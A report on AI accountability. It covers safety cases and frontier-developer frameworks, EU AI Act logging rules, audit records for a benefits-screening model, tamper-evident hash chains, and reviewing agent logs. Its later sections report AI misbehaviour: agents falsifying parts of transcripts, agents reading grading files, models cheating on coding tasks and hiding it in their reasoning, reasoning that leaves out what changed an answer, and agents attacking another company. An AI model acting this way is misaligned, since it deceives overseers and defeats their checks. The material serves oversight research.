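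Fatal crashes are too rare per mile for tests alone to show that a driverless car is safe, so UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to write a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must deal with, and it requires an independent assessor to review the result, but it sets no maximum crash rate. Assessors are more likely to agree on whether the argument covers a listed hazard than on whether it is convincing.

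UL 4600 reduces this weakness by requiring safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation that would show if part of the argument is wrong. If the agency's supplier argued that the model recognises every valid type of income statement, the agency could count the claims that the model refuses for a missing statement when the file contains one. A single confirmed case would disprove the supplier's argument, even if the model performed well on average.

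### The frontier developers' own frameworks

Developers of frontier models have written frameworks for dangers that the other standards hardly cover, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets legal duties in California and the EU. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. California's law defines catastrophic risk with almost the same figures, but it also counts serious injuries.

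The figure defines the harm, but it can't serve as a test before a release because there are no deaths to count yet. After a disaster, investigators could count the deaths but might still argue about whether the model "materially" contributed. Before a release, OpenAI has to estimate how likely such an event is, using risk tiers that describe what a model can do. Its tests are proxies for these tiers. A low score can help to rule out a dangerous capability, while a high score leads to further checks, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. OpenAI also treats the result of one round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

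Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. Published goals and regular risk reports replaced some earlier commitments to hold models back. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. The table separates what testers can measure from what requires judgment.

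| Threshold | What testers can measure | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber offence, Tier 3 | Whether a model finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help | How many systems count as "many", and whether test systems resemble real ones |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 | How much better novices do with the model than with the tools available in 2021 | How large an improvement is "meaningful" |
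| OpenAI, loss of control | Whether a model can hide flaws from expert reviewers or avoid monitoring in a test | Where the tiers should lie, since most of them are still exploratory |
| OpenAI, harmful manipulation | Little before release, as no tiers exist yet | Nearly everything, with reliance on monitoring after release |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | How well people with basic technical training do with the model's help | Whether the help is significant and could lead to a catastrophe |
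| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | How far a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour in experiments | Whether the change is substantial and the likely harm severe |

All three companies use measurements to raise an alarm and judgement to decide what it means. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case from August 2026, in which tests of Astra, a model then in development, showed significant advances over a few days. These results and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older document that the May framework draws on, a model at the critical level needs safeguards even during development. The company chose the more cautious reading, as it had with earlier models, but an outsider could not have predicted this from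 the scores.

OpenAI is also the final assessor of its own models. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outsider could most easily check the May framework's requirements about documents. OpenAI has to review the framework at least every 12 months, decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

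The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the May framework follows, has similar problems with wording. One measure requires developers to define and allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An auditor could check whether someone is named for each, but it is harder to tell what that person must do. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), issued by DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, applies three methods of legal interpretation to this measure and adds a detailed checklist, which should help assessors agree. The same part of the Code also requires developers to promote "a healthy risk culture", and it is difficult to imagine a test for that.

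### What is binding in December 2026

None of the standards above binds an organisation by itself. Even a harmonised European standard is optional, because a provider may show in another way that it complies with the Act.

| Standard | What it tests | Who may assess it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation or a certification body | No |
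| EN 18286 | How a provider manages quality under the AI Act | The provider or an outside body | No, but it gives a presumption of conformity |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Outcomes that the organisation selects | The organisation or anyone it hires | No |
| AI Controls Matrix | Security and governance controls | Internal or outside auditors | No |
| AIUC-1 | Controls on AI agents, and their behaviour in tests | Outside auditors and testers | No |
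| AILuminate | A chatbot's answers to hazardous prompts | MLCommons, for official grades | No |
| UL 4600 | The argument that a driverless vehicle is safe | The developer and an independent assessor | No |
| Frontier developers' frameworks | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The developer, with outside experts if it wishes | Partly, through California's law |

California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own written rules can face a penalty. How easily a regulator can prove a violation depends on how those rules are worded. A regulator could easily prove that a company missed a 30-day deadline, but would struggle to show that it made a "holistic judgment" wrongly. The White House accord, by contrast, is voluntary.

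In the EU, duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not give them a presumption of conformity. Bans on certain uses of AI also apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that this year's changes to the Act did not suspend the bans or the developers' duties.

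The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies to systems made for this purpose, and to other systems if such output is a foreseeable and "reproducible" outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Testers can check whether an output is reproducible by trying to produce it again. Whether the safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgement, although the regulation's introductory text gives examples such as filters and refusal training.

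The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The same regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits, hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have started. The legislators cited the late standards as one reason for the delay, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

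Most Annex III systems will not need an outside assessor even then. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, explains that their providers usually check the systems themselves, a route called internal control, while AI in regulated products typically goes to a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. BSI, which sells certificates, promotes certification under EN 18286 in its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) as a possible way to gain the presumption of conformity, but the presumption comes from following the standard. It also covers only quality management, so the supplier of the benefits model could meet EN 18286 in full and still have to show separately that the model's accuracy was "appropriate".

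If the agency were in the EU and already using its model, it might have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules apply to systems in service before 2 December 2027 only once their design changes significantly after that date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An update like Monday's could therefore bring the deadline forward by more than two years if it counts as a significant design change.

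## What must be recorded about an algorithmic decision?

Anyone investigating Monday's faulty update will want to know what the model did with a particular claim, and whether it would have done the same a week earlier. An audit trail is complete enough if an outsider can reconstruct the decision without the operator's help. The outsider must be able to trace the claim from the documents received to any payment made, and identify the software or person that acted at each step. They don't need to be able to rerun the model, which may be impossible.

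The agency can test its audit trail every month. It could give two outside assessors the records of 20 random refusals, but no access to staff, and ask each to write down what the system decided, on what evidence and under which rule. If their accounts differ or have gaps, the records lack a field or contain codes that only insiders understand.

### The record of one refusal

The table gives a complete record for one claim that the updated model wrongly refused, with invented details.

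| Field | Entry | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and time | Claim 20817, decided Monday 5 October 2026, 10:42:07, UTC+2 | To place the decision before or after other events |
| System and model version | Screening system 3.8 with model 5.2, installed at 07:00 that day in place of 5.1 | To connect the decision with an update |
| Configuration | Instructions version 14, randomness setting 0, automatic refusal from 0.90 confidence | Staff can change these without changing the model |
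| Input | Application form and three attachments, the second an income statement of the new type | To decide the claim afresh |
| Retrieved documents | Guidance on proof of income, 1 September edition, which accepts the new type | To tell a faulty model from outdated guidance |
| Output | "Refuse: income statement missing" | A second run may give a different answer |
| Confidence | 0.97 | It determined whether a caseworker saw the claim |
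| Rule applied | No payment without proof of income | To check the refusal against the law |
| Human reviewer and override | None on 5 October. On 8 October caseworker 117 found the statement and reversed the refusal | To establish who could have stopped the error |
| Effect on the person | €640 a month withheld, refusal letter sent 5 October, arrears paid 12 October | To measure the harm and check the repair |

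An outsider can locate the fault from this record alone. The file contains an income statement that is acceptable under the guidance, but the output lists it as missing. The model had been in service for less than four hours. A search for claims refused on the same ground by the same model version would then produce a list of others to check.

The confidence of 0.97 belongs in the record because it is the reason the claim bypassed the caseworkers. It is poor evidence that the refusal was right, since a model can be confidently wrong. The entry for a human reviewer needs their name, their authority to decide, the trigger for stepping in and the route for escalating a problem. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the last three as evidence of human oversight and does not accept an organisational chart as a substitute. The times at which a reviewer opened and closed each file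 are also useful for checking whether they had time to review it. Someone who confirms 200 refusals an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which is too little for a proper review.

### What agents add

If the agency replaced the model with an AI agent that can search files, run other software and delegate tasks to a second agent, a record of only the input and final output would leave out most of what happened. The log would also need each tool call with its result, each message between agents, each delegated task and the permission that allowed each action. The log of the same refusal might look like this:

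| Step | Who acted | Action | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screening agent | Opens claim 20817 | Read claim files, granted by the head of claims |
| 2 | Screening agent | Asks the document agent to find proof of income | Delegate reading tasks |
| 3 | Document agent | Runs a form-recognition tool, which returns "type unknown" | Read this one file |
| 4 | Document agent | Sends the message "no income statement found" | Reply to the screening agent |
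| 5 | Screening agent | Refuses the claim | Refuse without review from 0.90 confidence |

The mistake happened between steps 3 and 4, when "type unknown" became "not found". An investigator who had only the final output would probably blame the screening agent, and perhaps the wrong supplier. Every entry should include the run's identifier and a reference to the step that caused that entry. Investigators can then gather the entries from several computers and put them in order even if the computers' clocks differ.

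Each agent also needs its own identity. If the screening agent logs in with a caseworker's account, the claims database will attribute its actions to the caseworker. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that would let others see that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a credential that links an agent to the person who delegated the task and to the limits of that person's permission. The credential builds on the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. It can establish that the head of claims authorised the agent to read files, but not whether she understood what the agent would do with them.

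Logs from different suppliers are easier to combine if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is drafting a shared format. In this format, a "span" describes one operation, such as a model call, and a "trace" links the spans of a run. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that produced the response. A program might request "gpt-4" and receive a response from "gpt-4-0613", and only the second name identifies the version.

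The format requires less information than an outsider needs. Every span must contain the type of operation and the model's provider. Programs add the agent's identifier, version and data source only where these exist or apply. They omit the prompts and the system's instructions unless someone opts in, so a default trace of the refusal would not contain the claim. The agency would probably also have to add its own fields for permissions and human reviewers. The format may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* announces a move to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reports that this repository marks the conventions as "Development".

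### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but leaves most of their contents open. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a system be able to automatically record events throughout its life that are relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act sets out these purposes but prescribes no format or fields.

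The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. These must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A refused claimant would benefit from a similar list, but the Act has none for benefits systems. Its three purposes also concern the system as a whole, not helping one person contest one decision. A log of error codes and daily refusal rates could arguably serve all three and still fail the outsider's test.

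Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on the deployer. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Each party has to keep only the logs under its own control, so if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the agency's contract should give it access to them. For benefits systems, these duties begin in December 2027 with the rest of the high-risk rules.

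Six months is a short time to keep logs when a fault can go unnoticed for longer. The unlawful cancellations in Australia ran for about 17 months before outside lawyers spotted them, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the records of the first 11. A benefits agency could reasonably interpret an "appropriate" retention period as lasting until the appeal deadline. The 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex did not change the wording of the three articles, but they empowered the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to order operators under its direct supervision to retain data it needs to check compliance. Such an order cannot recover logs deleted before it was issued.

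A forthcoming international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, gives more detail. In the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a log entry can include the time, the source, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. Possible triggers for an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, user requests, signs that the model's performance is drifting, and human intervention. The organisation chooses which events to log according to risk, and must explain and justify its choice in its technical documentation.

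That choice matters in the benefits case, where the faulty model ran without a software error and returned what looked like ordinary refusals. A log limited to errors and anomalies could have missed all 1,200. The draft's introduction notes that developers often cannot tell what is important to log until a system is running. For a system that decides on people's income, this is a good reason to record every decision.

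*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that a European companion, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. An adoption project listed by DIN, the German standards body, already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. The companion is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 should follow on 14 June. If both dates hold, providers will have less than six months to apply the standards before the duties begin.

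### Event recorders in cars

Vehicle regulators have gone further and specified which events must be recorded. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. It requires a recorder that logs when the system switched on or off, when and why it prompted the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre, detected a collision or had a severe failure. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second. Investigators must be able to tell which software version was running and to read the data through a standard interface after a crash, even if the car has lost its main power supply. A separate event data recorder, compulsory in all new cars in the EU since July 2024, stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash.

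In a hypothetical crash, a car hits a stationary lorry. According to the first recorder, the system switched on at 13:41:05, asked the driver to take over at 14:03:12 because of an unplanned event, and detected a collision at 14:03:20. It contains no entry for the driver taking control. Without needing the manufacturer to interpret the data, an investigator can conclude that the system was driving and gave eight seconds' warning, and can get the car's speed from the second recorder. But the regulations don't require either recorder to store camera images, so the investigator may be unable to tell why the system didn't react to the lorry sooner.

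The first recorder needs little data because regulators knew in advance that it would mainly be used to establish whether the person or the car was driving. The main question about a benefit refusal is whether it was right, which nobody can answer without the contents of the claim. Privacy rules differ for a similar reason. EU law forbids event data recorders to store anything that identifies the car or its owner, while the benefits agency has to know whom it refused so that it can pay them the arrears. The agency could still copy the fixed list of events, the practice of recording the software version with each event, and the standard interface.

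### Replaying a decision

An investigator who checks a refusal by giving the model the same claim again may get a different answer, because many language models generate text partly at random. Answers can vary even with the randomness set to zero. Horace He and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one prompt to an open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting and received 80 different answers. The main cause was that servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly affects how the computer rounds numbers. After they rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

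A replay therefore cannot replace the original output, but repeated replays can show what a model tends to do. If version 5.2 refuses the claim in 97 of 100 replays and version 5.1 refuses it in two, the update very probably caused the refusal. If both refuse it about three times in 100, the claimant was probably unlucky, and the agency has a problem that predates the update.

The experiment needs both versions, and suppliers often withdraw old ones before an appeal or inquiry begins. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps a replay possible, but it does not give an investigator the right to demand one, and it does not preserve the agency's own instructions and filters. GovAI, a research organisation, has proposed wider data preservation. In the meantime, the agency could require the supplier by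 contract to keep every version until the last appeal deadline has passed and to run tests on request.

### Personal data and storage

A full record of a benefit claim contains details of income, family and perhaps illness, so a leak could harm the people the record is meant to protect. EU data-protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires and gives people a right to erasure. That right has exceptions for legal obligations, official tasks and legal claims, so it would seldom force the agency to delete a record that an appeal might need. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the AI Act's six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The agency would have to justify keeping records longer, which is easier when an appeal is pending than when the data might just be useful one day.

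The agency can reduce the risk by keeping names apart from decision records and connecting the two with a code. It can also encrypt each claimant's data with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. Once the appeal period has passed, it can delete the attachments and keep only the version, the output and the ground for refusal. Researchers could still use these to study patterns in its refusals. The reduced records need protection too, because an unusual combination of details can identify someone even without a name.

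Cost is a fairly weak objection for the agency, which makes 1.2 million decisions a year at 600 an hour, eight hours a day and 250 days a year. If each record with its scanned documents takes up 5 megabytes, a year's records come to 6 terabytes, which would probably cost less than $200 a month to store at common cloud prices. Cost is a more serious objection for operators of chatbots with millions of users or agents that take hundreds of steps per task, and they often keep only a sample of their records.

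Sampling records can reveal a fault, but repairing the damage requires the records of everyone affected. If the agency kept 1% of its records, it would have about 12 of the 1,200 wrongful refusals, enough to reveal the pattern, but no full record for the other 1,188 people. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, programs should supply certain fields at the start of an operation because they can influence whether the software keeps the trace, but at that point nobody knows whether the claim will end in a refusal. The agency could instead choose which records to keep after each decision and keep every refusal, but it would then lose the records of wrongful approvals. It is simpler to keep the records of all decisions and sample only technical data such as memory use.

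### Why the model refused

The system refused claim 20817 on the ground "Income statement missing". The record proves that this ground was false, but it doesn't show why the model failed to recognise the document. To find the cause, an investigator has to change one thing at a time. If the investigator copies the same figures into the old layout and the model accepts the claim, the layout caused the refusal. The investigator needs the stored input to run this test.

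A claimant needs an explanation she can use. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to learn the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. In a February 2025 ruling on automated credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must give an intelligible description of the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. The raw log of an agent's run would probably not be enough either.

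Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit something that changed the answer, so a record of it may not explain the decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to test questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The UK AI Security Institute's figures on test recognition, cited earlier, show a similar gap in a newer model, which seldom mentioned unprompted the tests that it could identify when asked.

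A model's written reasoning can still be valuable evidence. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But training the model to avoid suspicious reasoning taught it to cheat without writing about it. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found written reasoning more dependable on tasks too hard for a model to solve without it. Models also seem to have limited control over what they write in their reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*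 (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word, 2.7% of the time, against 61.9% for its final answers.

These results mean that a factor's presence in the reasoning text is much stronger evidence that it influenced the decision than its absence is evidence that it did not. If the text for claim 20817 reads "unfamiliar form, treat as missing", the investigator has a good lead and can test it by changing the form. The claimant's nationality may have influenced the refusal even if the text never mentions it, so the investigator has to change the nationality and run the claim again to find out. The agency may not have the full text, because some suppliers of hosted models provide only a summary. TrueFoundry also points out that an OpenTelemetry trace does not expose a model's private reasoning.

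## How can anyone tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

The record of claim 20817 is useful to an investigator only if nobody has edited it since October and the agency has not lost or left out the records of other refusals. Cryptography can expose an edit if someone outside the agency holds a small piece of data. Because it cannot expose an event that nobody logged, an auditor also needs a second record that the logged system did not write.

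### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. The common SHA-256 method always produces a hash 32 bytes long. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The table shows three entries from the agency's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

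| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash if someone edits entry 1 and recalculates the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 20817, refuse | 0000 | 7c1e | e35b |
| 2 | Claim 20818, approve | 7c1e | b90a | 18c4 |
| 3 | Claim 20819, approve | b90a | 42df | f672 |

If an official changes "refuse" to "refer to caseworker" in entry 1, that entry's hash becomes e35b. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. If the official also corrects entry 2, its hash changes to 18c4 and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the edit, the official would have to recalculate every later entry.

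The last entry in a hash chain has the least protection because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions at ten positions, and the chain exposed every edit except the one to the final entry.

### Lodging a hash with an outsider

The agency's own administrators can defeat a plain hash chain, because calculating a hash requires no secret. In the prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, recording and chaining an entry took about 48 microseconds. At that speed, someone with full access to the log could edit one refusal and recompute the chain for a year's 1.2 million entries in about a minute, and the new chain would pass every internal check.

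Every evening, the agency can send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its oversight body. The outsider learns nothing about the claims from the 32-byte hash. An auditor can later recalculate the chain up to that evening and compare the result with the outsider's copy. If anyone has since altered an earlier entry, the two hashes will differ.

Specialists call this anchoring. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explained that proving a document existed before a certain moment requires an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). For its event, Surety prints a summary hash in the *New York Times* every week (Surety, *Our Technology*),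 so a forger would have to replace the copies in every library.

An anchor protects only the entries made before it. If the agency anchors its log every evening, an official can alter the records of any of that day's 4,800 decisions until then without leaving a trace. With hourly anchors, at most 600 records are exposed at a time.

Some recent proposals for AI agents put the hashes on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap secondary network, with one anchor per 100 entries, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. For the agency, that would be about $28 or $83,000 a year. They recommend it for organisations that distrust each other and have no agreed holder for the hashes. The agency already has an oversight body, so an hourly email to that body would be enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that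 outsiders still have to trust the operator if a log stays within the operator's own domain, so sending the hashes to another of the agency's servers would not be enough.

An operator can anchor a log and still delete personal data from it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, the chain covers a hash of each record's content, not the encrypted content, so the operator can erase the content and the chain will still verify.

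### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check her own refusal against an anchored hash, a claimant would need data on every later entry in the chain. For a log of 80 million events, this might come to 800 megabytes, according to Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. Their own method needed 3 kilobytes. It uses a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes the entries, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left. With four claims, the tree looks like this:

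```
             root = hash of P and Q
            /                      \
   P = hash of A and B     Q = hash of C and D
      /         \             /         \
     A           B           C           D
   20817       20818       20819       20820
```

The claimant in case 20817 hashes her own record to get A. The agency gives her an inclusion proof, B and Q. She calculates P from A and B, then the root from P and Q, and compares the result with the root that the oversight body holds. If the two match, her record was in the log, in this form, when the agency lodged the root.

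Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for about a million entries (2^20) takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The claimant doesn't see anyone else's record, but the agency should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, she could guess the contents of claim 20818 and test her guess against B.

Auditors can use the same tree to check that the agency has only added entries. If the agency adds four more, the new root is the hash of the old root and one other hash. An auditor who kept the old root therefore needs only that other hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

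The best-known use of such logs is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. Its designers introduced it after hackers broke into a Dutch certificate issuer in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless there is evidence that at least two logs have accepted it. *Right to History* (2026) proposes the same kind of log for the actions of AI agents.

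A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of a log and show one to claimants and the other to auditors. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that their checks do not prevent this, so users have to trust each log's operator to some extent. As a remedy, Crosby and Wallach suggest that the people who receive roots pass them on to auditors at once, or that the operator publish each root where everyone can see it. The agency could print the latest root on every refusal letter.

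### False entries and missing entries

These methods protect a log entry whether or not it is true. The updated model falsely logged "income statement missing" for claim 20817, and a hash chain would have preserved that entry unchanged. Sometimes the falsehood is deliberate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale.

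The program that runs an AI agent, often called a harness, usually writes the agent's log as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, modified one harness so that it left the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The harness's own hash chain still verified on all 28. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved incomplete logs on 19 of 28 runs with one model because it didn't record replies it had rejected. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

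Financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies this distinction to agents with an invented example. An agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. Every signature is valid, but the company's mail server delivered four such emails, and nobody could have discovered the fourth from the log alone.

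### Keeping a second record

The most direct remedy is a second log, written by a component that the logged system cannot reach. Dai and colleagues recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. A program then compared this log with the harness's own, looking for entries that appeared in only one of them. In the strictest test, with rules fixed in advance, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

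Recording only the messages would not have been enough. In another test, the harness changed a failed result into a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the recorded messages contained the same false result. The process record revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, 2026) also monitors agents from outside, because an agent's own record can omit what its subprocesses did. In 7% of cases where an agent passed all three attempts at a task, it had read the files used for grading.

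A second log adds little if the same person can edit both, so the agency should give the second one to administrators who cannot change the model and do not report to the head of claims. The software company's records may provide a further check. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each was identical to their own. The company's copies would be less reassuring in a dispute over Monday's update, because both the company and the agency might prefer to hide it.

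Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries, but only if something other than the logged system assigns them. If the post room numbers each claim on arrival, a simple program can find the gap in a log that jumps from 20816 to 20818. If the screening system assigns a number only when it writes an entry, a claim that it fails to log never gets a number, and the sequence looks complete.

The agency can also check its log against records that other organisations keep for their own purposes. If the log contains 900 refusals for one day but the printing firm posted 912 refusal letters, at least 12 of the letters have no matching refusal in the log. A logged refusal with no matching letter is also worth checking for, because the claimant may not know she can appeal.

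A mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of misconduct. In the email example, the agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao would leave the question open until another record shows who sent the email. One confirmed refusal missing from the log is enough to show that the log is incomplete, but showing that it is complete requires an independent record of every refusal. Some decisions leave no outside trace. If the model moved certain claims to the bottom of the queue, neither the printing firm nor the bank would have a record of it.

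When no complete second record exists, a sample can show roughly how much of a log is missing. METR randomly selected 100 messages that agents had sent one another and looked for each in the transcripts it had received from OpenAI. It concluded that the agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but gaps in their transcripts reduced its coverage to a little over 90%. The first set OpenAI supplied contained only about 285 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators eventually reviewed.

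### Who reads the log?

Crosby and Wallach note that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. The events recorded in such a log also go unnoticed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate issuer created 12 certificates without permission for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. All 12 were in the public Certificate Transparency logs. Cloudflare runs such a log and alerts customers to suspicious certificates, yet it learned of these only from outsiders in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the company's alerts did not cover this type of certificate and that it had too many certificates to review by hand. Its staff also misjudged the first two outside reports.

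Agent logs are much harder to read than lists of certificates. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, METR and Redwood reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The three investigators had six days on site, and they gave most of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable", using about $400,000 of computing credits.

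The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of those they were reading about. They all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. But an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

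Experiments suggest that AI models are fairly good at finding what went wrong from a log but poor at noticing that someone has altered it. In tests by Dai and colleagues, three models correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. When the researchers carefully changed one passage in each of a set of logs, two of the models flagged about half of the altered logs. The third flagged 85%, but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones. Mechanically comparing a log with a second log detects alterations much more reliably than any of these readers.

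Better-organised logs reduce reading. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for one safety check and got 79 results, only one of them correct. When safety checks had a separate field, the search returned only the correct entry. For text that still needs interpretation, *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that links each finding to its source passage so that a person can check it. It warns that AI readers can overstate their confidence and that human reviewers may then read too much into the results. There are few established methods for analysing logs, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) notes that much of the existing knowledge is in blog posts and internal reports.

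The benefits agency could test an AI reader using the same arithmetic as for the screening model. If caseworkers recheck 299 random records that the AI reader passed as correct and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the records it passes are wrong. This takes about 25 hours at five minutes a record. Rechecking 299 transcripts at 50 hours each would take one person more than seven years.

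## How are AI incidents classed by severity?

When complaints about refused claims reach the benefits agency on Wednesday, someone has to decide whether they are serious enough to wake a manager or switch off the model. Severity classes set out the response to each kind of incident, including who else must be told, before anyone is under pressure.

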